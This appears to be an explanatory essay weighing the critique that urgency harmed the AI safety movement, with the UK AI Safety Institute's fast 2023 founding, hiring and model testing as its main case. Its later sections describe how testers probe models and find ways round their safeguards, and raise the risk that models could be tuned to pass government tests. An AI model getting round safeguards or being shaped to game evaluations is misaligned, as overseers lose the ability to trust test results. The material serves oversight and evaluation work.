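# Fast AI safety actions later credited as successes

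## What is the claim that urgency harmed AI safety, and what would count against it?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, above all harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The people who do this work, pay for it and campaign for it form a loose movement. It began in the 2000s in online discussions, many of them on the forum LessWrong, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in California. In the 2010s it drew much of its money and many of its recruits from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes a small, vocal core of AI practitioners and academics and a broader effective altruist coalition around them.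 Members have never settled on a name. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay, they moved from "AI safety" to "AI alignment" rather than fight over the older term, and then lost the newer one to outsiders as well. (Alignment, in the technical sense, means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

Many members of the AI safety movement believe that humanity has little time left to make advanced AI safe. Some critics, most of them members themselves, say that this belief and the fear that goes with it caused or worsened the movement's worst mistakes, such as helping to found the companies that now race to build the most powerful systems. This claim is the urgency critique. Defenders can answer with counter-cases, which are things that people concerned about AI risk did quickly and that others now count as successes. One is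 the institute that the British government set up in 2023 to test AI models. Critics make different versions of the claim, and whether a counter-case refutes it depends on the version.

### Why many members think time is short

The belief rests on comparing an estimate of how soon AI systems will match people at most intellectual work with an estimate of how long it will take to make such systems safe. Forecasts of the date vary widely. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) lists three median forecasts for roughly human-level AI as of April 2024. A survey with 1,714 respondents gave 2047, while the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave 2031 and 2032.

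Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument about the other estimate in a 2023 article for Time, excerpted in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all*. More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky wrote that making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. Thirty years from 2023 is 2053, which is later than all three medians. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is less pessimistic. It judges the problem probably less hard than the Apollo programme and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20% of the work, but still finds them off track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

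Another worry is that once AI systems can do AI research, progress might accelerate until the transition to superhuman AI takes months or weeks. Four of the experts McLean interviewed thought something like this likely and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger, one of the four, found it highly plausible that the world would go from still looking normal to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

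People's estimates of how much time they have change with the news. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast popular in the movement, recounts that short forecasts spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that by the end of the year forecasts were longer than before those models appeared. So "urgent" has meant two years to some members and fifteen to others, and sometimes both to the same person within a year. This matters for the critique because advice that suits a two-year emergency may be bad for a fifteen-year one.

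### Urgency and speed

Perceived urgency is the belief or feeling, correct or not, that little time remains to act. Speed is the time from the decision to act, or from the event that prompted it, to the result. People tend to confuse the two, and most casual versions of the argument on either side depend on that confusion.

Speed and fear often occur separately. An official rushing to finish a bill before parliament's summer recess may feel no dread. Fear without speed is just as common. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a member recalls reading Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism in 2022, finding it frightening and intellectually convincing, and then not doing much about it. The danger "didn't feel that real" until a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Yudkowsky's article expresses as much urgency as anyone in the movement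 has, yet it calls for a halt to AI development, followed by decades of safety work.

A fast success therefore counts against the urgency critique only with some sign that those involved believed time was short and acted on that belief. Otherwise, it is evidence only about speed. Conversely, several of the mistakes the critics describe took most of a decade to unfold. Such slow drift is hard to blame on haste, though the people involved may have been anxious throughout.

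### What the critics blame

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking for people in and around the movement, offered two principles in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). The first is that the right response depends on the time-scale. People can get more done for a while in ways that leave them less able later, such as skipping sleep, calling in favours or running up debt. This may make sense over five hours, but someone who skips sleep tonight will probably achieve less over a year. The second is that the response depends on whether people know what would help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what the emergency requires, and may sensibly sacrifice health and curiosity to work overtime at a mind-numbing job. Someone who does not know what would help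 should keep those general capacities, because they are more likely to prove useful than whatever could be gained by sacrificing them.

Salamon applied these principles to AI and recommended something close to normal life. Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk were only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. The recommendation depended less on dates than on Salamon's view that the movement had a poor understanding of how to create safety. Salamon also allowed that an emergency can do a person good by clearing away habit and complacency, and suggested judging its effect by whether the person's long-term capacities are growing or shrinking. One reader replied that emergencies are attractive because every move in them is forced, which spares people the harder judgments.

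Salamon claims only that people give up too much by hurrying when the emergency is long or when they do not know what to do. By this reasoning, haste should help a project with a near deadline and familiar steps, so the success of such a project would fit Salamon's account rather than refute it.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) comes closest to blaming the emotion itself. Its author, who joined the rationalist community around LessWrong in 2011, thinks the community has relied on one strategy for about two decades, frightening people into action. The essay argues that fear helps people in a burning house but not in one sinking slowly into quicksand, because nobody can stay in fight or flight for decades, and the occupants end up exhausted and in the same danger. It also argues that the strategy does moral harm, because terrified people lose hold of ordinary decency and burnt-out people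 forget why it mattered. It further speculates that early trauma colours how some members see the world, which the author admits is hard to test and may be wrong.

The essay proposes only that the community stop and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. The first commenter objected to the date, writing that most people with fairly short forecasts consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence to them. That seems right, but it weakens the proposed test more than the underlying argument, which is about fear that lasts for twenty years. A few months of intense work under a deadline, however well it turned out, would be little evidence against that argument.

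Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives urgency a smaller and more specific role. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Ngo argued that it does this more than other advocacy groups because its members reason from consequences, focus on elites, and feel a stronger sense of urgency and responsibility. Many members think that the rest of the world will not act until it is too late, and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. Power-seeking then provokes resistance, and Ngo listed hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire funding and the rise of an accelerationist movement as examples. The resistance alarms the planners, who then seek more control and provoke more resistance.

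Urgency is one of three causes at the start of that chain, and Ngo added that it is often appropriate. The harm comes through attempts to control other people. A later commenter doubted even this, arguing that AI safety was bound to become a polarised issue in the United States once voters cared about it, however cooperatively the movement behaved. If so, much of the backlash has little to do with power-seeking and even less with urgency.

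By 2026 Ngo had moved further from urgency as an explanation. *What just happened?*, part of a series on the past decade of alignment research, describes how researchers who meant to make AI safe did much to make it powerful. Ngo traces this to two failures. First, when individuals considered what would happen if they held back, they could imagine any number of futures, and they tended to settle on ones that justified the work they already wanted to do. A common argument was that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Ngo points out that in the case of ChatGPT, the others were probably safety-minded researchers with the same excuse. Second, the community failed to correct these individuals because members were afraid to criticise powerful people in public. As a personal example, Ngo describes strongly downvoting a post that questioned the movement's reluctance to criticise AI companies,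 and now thinks the motive was fear of alienating OpenAI.

One of the arguments that Ngo criticizes does concern time. An "overhang" is a stock of some input to AI progress, such as computing power, that developers have not yet used. If they suddenly use it, capabilities could jump. Some safety researchers inferred that it was better to push AI forward early, using up the overhang so that later progress would be slower and safer. Ngo answers that earlier progress normally leads to more progress later, and that the argument works only if some other input stays scarce. Yet safety-minded people found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and the supply of chips, until hardly any scarce input remained. They hurried on purpose, but because of a theory about how AI would develop, which a person could hold without feeling any urgency.

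Ngo, the critic with the longest list of mistakes, gives some role to fear of running out of time. The series mentions people who feel they must have an impact soon, and whose worry about short timelines narrows their thinking. But Ngo no longer blames haste for the most important mistake on the list, the founding of OpenAI. Ngo reports having once attributed it to Silicon Valley's habit of acting fast, and now sees in it a bias toward gaining power.

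Other critics who make similar arguments mention urgency even less. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work hastens dangerous capabilities. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* blames incentives. It argues that people should demand an overwhelming case for capabilities work, because money and prestige reward it, but that they settle for a plausible one. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* has fear in the headline, but the text blames technologists' ambition and everyone else's capacity to ignore warnings, such as Elon Musk's 2017 warning to US state governors.

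One critique implies the opposite, that the serious mistake was too little urgency. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* faults Open Philanthropy, for years the movement's largest funder, for bad forecasts and bad estimates of the danger, and says these beliefs controlled its funding. Its example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, whose central estimate for transformative AI was around 2050.

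The critics' cases overlap less than one might expect:

| Critic | Cases named |
|---|---|
| Salamon | Burnout from very long hours on alignment tasks or machine-learning internships; lost hobbies and intellectual interests; romantic and family plans put off |
| *Consider chilling out in 2028* | CFAR's part in inspiring Musk to create OpenAI; Machiavellian tactics; deceit about what projects were for |
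| Ngo, 2024 | Safety advocates' involvement in founding three leading AI companies; drives for money and for influence in governments and companies; secrecy about research and models; recruitment of students |
| Ngo, 2026 | Training language models on human ratings; the scaling-up of GPT-2 and GPT-3; WebGPT, a web-browsing model that preceded ChatGPT; the launch of ChatGPT |
| *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* | Funding decisions that rested on bad forecasts |

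Ngo also lists mistakes in progress, which *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) reproduces and partly disputes. The list includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, too much trust in the AI company Anthropic, conformity in political thinking, and attempts to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously. The reply agrees about the research and the conformity, but defends the approach to government as one of the few ways to deal with companies that care little about safety. That disagreement matters for the counter-cases because most of them involve work with or on governments. If one of them succeeded, it would count against Ngo's distrust of such work, even if it had taken ten years.

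### What 17 experts named as mistakes

These views come from people who chose to write criticism. Euan McLean's interviews are a rough check on whether others in the field agree. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that changed somewhat along the way. The last question asked whether the community had made any big mistakes or was making them now. McLean chose people for variety of opinion and background, seniority, and ease of access. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone interviewed accepted to some degree that AI could threaten human existence.

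The most common complaint, from nine of the 17, was that the movement relied too much on long theoretical arguments with little evidence. Eight called it too insular. Six criticised its communication with the wider public, and four of those thought some of its advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all founded partly out of concern for safety, was probably bad, and three found the movement too close to these companies. Four said members deferred too readily to a few leading thinkers. Three thought campaigns to pause AI development were a mistake, while one favoured a pause. Three said the movement had long underrated public outreach and government policy.

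Hurry is not among the themes. Some of the complaints suggest the movement was too slow, including that it came late to policy. Ben Cottier thought it should have prepared better for AI risk becoming a mainstream subject. The only large issue that both the interviewees and the urgency critics raise is the founding of the AI companies, which the interviewees discuss in terms of racing and conflicts of interest. Not all of them counted it as a loss. Jamie Bernardi suggested that OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT set off the rush of interest in AI policy. That rush created the conditions for most of the fast actions that defenders now cite.

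The absence of hurry from McLean's interview findings doesn't prove much. McLean warns that "N respondents held view X" means only that at least N people thought the point important enough to raise, and nobody asked them about urgency. People who share a sense of urgency may also fail to notice how it affects them. And the interviews are not independent of the published criticism, since Ngo was among the 17 and gave McLean the argument about power-seeking. Still, if a felt lack of time had been widely understood as the root of the movement's errors, it would probably have come up often enough for McLean to record it. Many people recognise the mistakes, but only a minority seem to attribute them to urgency.

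### How strong is the claim?

One can state the urgency critique at three strengths, and a counter-case does something different to each.

The strongest version of the claim is that urgency always harms AI safety. A single counterexample would refute it, provided that the people involved felt short of time and the outcome was good. But no critic discussed above holds this version, so refuting it doesn't answer any of them. It appears, if anywhere, in slogans.

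A more moderate version of the claim is that urgency usually harms AI safety. Because this is a claim about a rate, one success is little evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten urgent actions go badly, each independently of the rest. The chance of at least one success in ten such actions is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the critic should expect twelve successes in forty. Anyone who looked for four or five fast successes would therefore find them even if the critic were right. The critics' own examples are also weak evidence, since critics noticed them largely because they had gone wrong. A proper test would need a list of urgent decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a matching list of unhurried ones. The second list is needed because if seven in ten unhurried actions also go badly, urgency has made no difference.

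The third version of the claim, which the more careful critics defend, is that urgency harms certain kinds of decision. For Salamon, these are decisions made during a long emergency that is poorly understood. For Ngo, they are, roughly, decisions that gather power or advance AI capabilities. A counter-case bears on such a claim only if it is a decision of the relevant kind. For example, the fact that a government quickly set up a team to test AI models is little evidence about whether frightened people should found AI companies, because only the first decision is easy to reverse. A critic who defends this version should say in advance which decisions it covers. Otherwise the critic can dismiss each new success as the wrong kind of decision, and the claim becomes impossible to refute. Even a success that the claim does cover shows only that urgency does not always harm decisions of that kind.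 Showing that it does not usually harm them again requires comparing rates, this time only among those decisions.

### What makes a fast action a success

An action credited as a fast success matters to this argument only if it was fast and it worked. Neither is obvious from the praise it receives, so it helps to ask the same five questions about every case.

Measuring how fast an action was requires two dates, one for the decision or the event that prompted it and one for the result. It also requires a comparison with similar actions, since six months is quick for setting up a new public body but very slow for an open letter. When people prepared for years and then acted within a week, both the preparation time and the week matter.

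Participants have reasons to praise their own work, and so do the politicians who funded it. Praise from people with nothing to gain is stronger evidence of success. Testimony from opponents can be the strongest, but not always, because a lobby that has lost a vote may exaggerate the power of whoever beat it. People also give credit for different achievements, such as how quickly a team hired its staff or what the staff later found out.

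What measurable result followed? A measurable result can be counted or looked up without asking for an opinion, such as a model that outsiders tested before its release or a clause that a legislature struck from a bill. Attending a meeting or signing a statement is an activity, and the result is what the attendees or signatories did afterwards.

The money spent on a fast action is easier to count than any harm it did. If Ngo is right about backlash, some of that harm reaches the movement years later, as distrust. Salamon gives reason to think that urgency can also harm the people who do the work and limit what they can do next. Acting fast can also harm people whom nobody had time to consult. They seldom write the histories, so their accounts are harder to find.

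How much of each action remains in December 2026? Some are now more than three years old, long enough for governments to change and for companies to drop promises that have become inconvenient. An action can also survive only in part. An organisation may keep its staff and budget while its purpose shifts, and a company may leave a promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it.

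## How did the UK build an AI safety institute in about six months?

The British government announced £100 million for a new AI team, the Taskforce, on 24 April 2023 and launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, 192 days later. Most of the work of building it happened after Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the team's chair on 18 June, 137 days before the launch. Ministers created the institute by giving the Taskforce a new name, a narrower job and a promise of longer funding.

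### From the £100 million to the launch

The government first announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security strategy, and its original purpose was mostly economic. In a press release on 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers promised "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and broad adoption of these models across the economy. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and AI for public services, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They mentioned safety often, but mainly because people would be more willing to use systems they trusted.

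Eight weeks later, the priorities had changed. Ministers announced Hogarth's appointment in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* and made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn.

In between, in May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting, where, Sunak recalled, the three said that the pace of development had surprised even them. But the Taskforce already had its budget in April, so the meeting could at most have turned it towards safety. It may not have done even that, because Sunak had evidently begun to worry beforehand. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s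 Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised the visitors by bringing up the risks himself, asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

| Date | Event | Days since the £100 million | Days since Hogarth's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Government announces the £100 million | 0 | – |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that AI companies will give access to their models | 49 | – |
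| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair | 55 | 0 |
| 7 September | First progress report; the team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | 136 | 81 |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the institute | 185 | 130 |
| 30 October | Second progress report | 189 | 134 |
| 2 November | The institute launches at the Bletchley Park summit | 192 | 137 |
| 5 February 2024 | Third progress report; testing of unreleased models has begun | 287 | 232 |

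The launch settled the team's purpose. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the Taskforce's safety research and its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it can go wrong. DSIT, which housed the Taskforce, kept the search for new public-sector uses of AI and the work of strengthening British AI capabilities, which had been ministers' main aims in April. A day after the launch, however, Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, described the Taskforce as a start-up created in April to evaluate frontier models.

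The change of purpose saved time because the government had already set aside money for something broader, so officials did not have to win a new budget first, as they normally would. The institute's modest powers also helped. DSIT said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for companies' decisions to release models. Ministers could create such a body without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, still described government plans to put it on a statutory footing.

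On launch day the institute had researchers, advisers, partner organisations and the offer of annual funding until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much public money. It had no chief executive, and the supercomputer that ministers had promised it was not yet ready. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's first task as putting in place the systems for testing models before release. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported on 5 February 2024 that this testing had begun. The institute therefore took about six months to assemble and up to nine to begin its central job.

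### Why they hurried

The people involved often said that time was short, but they gave different reasons. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told a technology conference on 12 June that "we must act – and act quickly" to keep Britain among the world's technology capitals. Hogarth worried more about AI itself. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he wrote that "time is of the essence", with the summit eight weeks away. In the second (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), published on 30 October, he expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. Ilott and Leung later wrote that they had to move fast "because AI moves fast".

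This is enough to make the Taskforce a case of perceived urgency as well as speed. The urgency was limited, because Hogarth was working towards a summit with a fixed date and a generation of models expected within months. Salamon objects to treating a long and poorly understood danger as an emergency, so she could accept most of Hogarth's urgency.

### What made the pace possible

The prime minister's backing probably mattered most, because several of the other advantages came from it. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, so he could take problems directly to the prime minister. This also gave the work some continuity, because Sunak remained prime minister while the technology secretary changed from Michelle Donelan in April to Chloe Smith in June and back to Donelan by September.

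Sunak also gave the Taskforce a senior member of his own staff, Ollie Ilott, who became its director. Ilott had led the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that, he had headed teams that worked on Brexit, both the negotiations and the legislation, and had been in charge of Covid strategy at the Cabinet Office during the pandemic's first year. He had experience of staffing teams and getting decisions out of Whitehall in a crisis, while Hogarth, who knew AI and the people who build it, joked in September that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Hogarth said Ilott had the energy of General Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project.

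Ministers also had a model for the new body in the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised them until they found a chair, helped design the body on that pattern in the spring of 2023, according to a TIME profile of him. Ministers took from the taskforce the idea of an expert chair with "agility and delegated authority", which meant that Hogarth could make decisions without seeking approval for each one. The model was less help in deciding what the new body should do. The Vaccine Taskforce knew what it had to obtain, whereas Ilott and Leung recall that there was "no playbook" for an AI safety institute.

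Outside partners supplied much of the substance of the Taskforce's work, which gave the government working methods and experienced people far sooner than it could have developed its own. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess before release whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help, agreed to work on risks just beyond the abilities of current models. Researchers at RAND, a research non-profit, also contributed to that programme. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, led the security firm Trail of Bits' work on the risks that AI poses to computer systems. The Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to help govern technology, lent the Taskforce its two co-founders. The Taskforce had 11 partners by 30 October and more than 20 by February.

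Several of the Taskforce's partners and some of its recruits belonged to the AI safety movement. Its researchers included people who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation behind ARC Evals and had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, joined the advisory board. These people had built up their skills over years, mostly before any government wanted them. That preparation helped the Taskforce move quickly, but the 137 days do not include it.

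The companies had promised British testers "early or priority access" to their models, but TIME reports that officials had agreed only that phrase with them, not the technical details. After the announcement, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant. The government then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system and that anyone holding them could use to run a copy. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

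There was still a risk that companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the government agreed that its testers would not type anything classified into the models. For instance, to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers could ask it about a harmless one that required similar skills.

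In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access". At the end of October the Taskforce was still working to secure it, and in the institute's founding paper the government promised only to seek the same access for the institute. The companies' commitment therefore can't have helped much with testing in 2023. It may have helped with recruitment, since no other government could offer researchers the prospect of examining unreleased models. The phrase was also vague enough for three chief executives to agree to it at one meeting, leaving the hard questions for later.

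The Taskforce relied on computing resources the government already had or had already decided to buy. It worked with 10 Downing Street's data science team so that Taskforce researchers could adapt existing models and study their inner workings without waiting for new machines. It also supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol to which the institute would get priority access. The government had committed about £900 million to computing in that spring's Budget, before Hogarth arrived.

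### How the Taskforce measured its progress

Hogarth judged the Taskforce by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had put a PhD on hold to join in April. Eleven weeks later the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by 30 October it had 150 years.

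Years of experience are an input, and a team could double them without testing a single model. In 2023 the Taskforce's main visible output was a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The chair also had reasons to make the figures look good, because he wrote the reports, compared them to the updates that start-ups send investors, and used them to invite job applications.

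The low starting point also exaggerates the growth. Going from three years of experience to 50 is a seventeenfold increase, but hiring a single professor with 15 years' experience would have been enough for a sixfold one. The baseline also leaves out AI specialists elsewhere in government. Hogarth didn't explain how he counted people who worked for the Taskforce part-time. Yarin Gal, its research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, was helping to plan the research before the summit.

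In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the department reported that the Taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which dates it to between 7 September and 2 November 2023. The team was small, but the department had done well to build it by the autumn, having employed one such researcher in June.

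The researchers' combined experience then grew more slowly, from 150 years in November to 168 in January, though the institute now had 23 technical researchers. Krueger had returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose recruitment the Taskforce had announced on 30 October, was no longer going to be a research director by 5 February. Hogarth wrote that they would "find other ways of collaborating". In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, he reported over 30 technical researchers but no longer mentioned their combined years of experience.

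### Rules on money and conflicts of interest

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but wrote in his first report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of DSIT, so the department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, answered to Parliament for its spending. The Treasury's ordinary controls applied, as did the department's policy on conflicts of interest and the rules on which jobs people may take after leaving government. Parliament could also question the chair in public. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee doing so on 12 September, less than three months after his appointment.

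Hogarth was an awkward choice to oversee the testing of AI companies' products because he invested in such companies. The government required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make those models safe. These included a stake in Anthropic, a company worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion. When the Lords committee asked for details, DSIT's permanent secretary replied that a joint statement of the measures, signed by the permanent secretary and Hogarth, was too commercially sensitive to publish. The committee received only a summary, so outsiders could not fully check how the government had applied its conflict-of-interest rules.

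Officials had more flexibility on pay. Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the hardest problem the Taskforce faced, and admitted that it could not match what companies paid. Just after the launch, the institute advertised jobs at £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. DSIT's 2024 advertisement *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* shows how the department reached such sums. It offered a base salary of £35,720 to £68,770 plus an allowance of £29,280 to £66,230, which made up nearly half the total. The contracts ran for 18 to 24 months.

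### Hiring without open competition

British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, may make exceptions. Its head, Stuart (2024), reminded departments that it initially approves exceptions for up to two years. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments and secondments. Departments can usually make temporary appointments on their own authority, subject to audit, but the Commission normally has to approve each appointment to a senior or highly paid post in advance.

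The Taskforce could have used these ordinary exceptions in 2023, and it did take people on secondment. The arrangement best known for speeding up the institute's hiring came later. The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, recounts in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that the institute approached it in 2024 because leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. Together they tried out "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments without open competition, on agreed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint and without asking permission each time. This helps explain how the institute grew after 2024, but not how the Taskforce assembled its first team in the summer and autumn of 2023.

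The department had to show that the work was urgent and that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The Commission limited the types of role and how the institute chose people, a process that included several technical and behavioural interviews. It allowed a small number of posts at first and more as the institute reported back and kept to the conditions. The Commission also publishes the names of people appointed at senior pay levels, except where confidentiality prevents it.

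The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments across government, 15 of them to the institute, including its head of testing, head of alignment and chief information security officer. Readers can see who got the jobs, but only after the appointments were made. Interviews can show that an appointee is good at the work, but not whether an open competition would have attracted someone better.

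The Commission's account of the pilot describes its own success, so its general audits are a useful check. It reviewed appointments that departments across the civil service made by exception, on their own authority, in July and August 2024, after several attracted public attention. It found fewer such appointments than usual and was largely satisfied with the procedures, but made six recommendations. In a follow-up that began in December 2025, it found that only about half of the organisations had fully carried them out.

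All 15 of the institute's listed appointments were to 24-month temporary posts, the longest term the Commission approves at first. They will run out around 2027, and the institute will have to get extensions, find permanent posts for these people or recruit again.

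## Has the UK institute been a success?

The institute has done well at the job its founders gave it, finding out what the most capable AI models can do and telling the government. Its staff have tested dozens of models, and AI companies have fixed weaknesses the staff found. In November 2026 a prime minister from a rival party to Sunak's drew on the staff's advice when he called for global rules. The institute is much weaker as a safeguard. It cannot make any company hand over a model, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to delay its access to the newest American models.

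### Staff, money and methods

Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts in October 2026, more than three times as many as in May 2024. Its founding £100 million had already made it large for a body of its kind. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

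Most of the experts' work is testing. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during its first year, describes their methods. They begin with automated tests, in which software puts many questions to a model and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by specialists. To measure hacking skill, they hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model some tools and see whether it can find the flag. Specialists also probe a model by hand, for instance by asking for help with each step of a crime. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

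Companies usually want to release a model soon after finishing it, so the testers sort these methods into tiers. A light round of automated tests takes one or two weeks, including checks and a written report. If the tests find something worrying, the testers spend another week or two on manual work, and the most serious findings may take several more weeks.

These tests can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that finds the flag has the skill, but a more determined user might have got a failing model to succeed with better instructions, extra training or better tools. The testers admitted that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out everything a model can do. They also thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

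Ilott and Leung reported that the institute's staff evaluated 16 models in its first year. By December 2025, when the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the total had passed 30. These totals include both pre-release tests and tests of models that anyone could already use. In *Early lessons*, the institute mentioned only "several" pre-release tests. By then it had published results for just four models, and Ilott and Leung explained that much of the rest was too sensitive to release, which makes the tests harder for outsiders to judge.

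Inspect, the institute's testing software, is easier to judge because anyone can download it. Researchers can write a test once and run it on many models, with the prompts, tools and grading handled the same way each time. The institute released it for free, and on its first anniversary added dozens of ready-made tests. By then, other governments and some leading developers were using it. Two years later, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) listed several national safety institutes and independent evaluators among its users, including some in the United States. People adopt free software for many reasons, but professional testers who could build their own tools have little reason to use a bad one. Inspect would also remain available if every company stopped cooperating with the institute.

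### What the testers found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, a figure they take from its parent department's annual report. These are usually ways around a model's safeguards. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Those were weaknesses that officials had used AI to look for in the government's own computer systems, so the larger figure does not measure how well the institute tests models.

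In September 2025 the American standards agency NIST (2025) pointed to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements they had made after work by NIST's AI testing centre, in partnership with the institute. OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. This is the clearest evidence that the institute has made particular products safer, though neither company could say how many people would otherwise have exploited the flaws.

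The *Trends Report* shows that such fixes have limits, because the institute's experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. But for biological misuse, the expert effort needed rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. That would probably stop a casual user, though a determined specialist could still get through.

The institute's most closely watched subject has been the hacking skill of AI models. According to the *Trends Report*, models completed fewer than one in ten apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half in 2025. The length of task they could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 ministers wrote to British businesses with an estimate from the institute that it was doubling every four months, as Tom Quinn reported for the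 technology site Digit. They wrote because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. The institute was among the few organisations allowed to try it. According to the law firm Wiggin's *cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, ministers passed on the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

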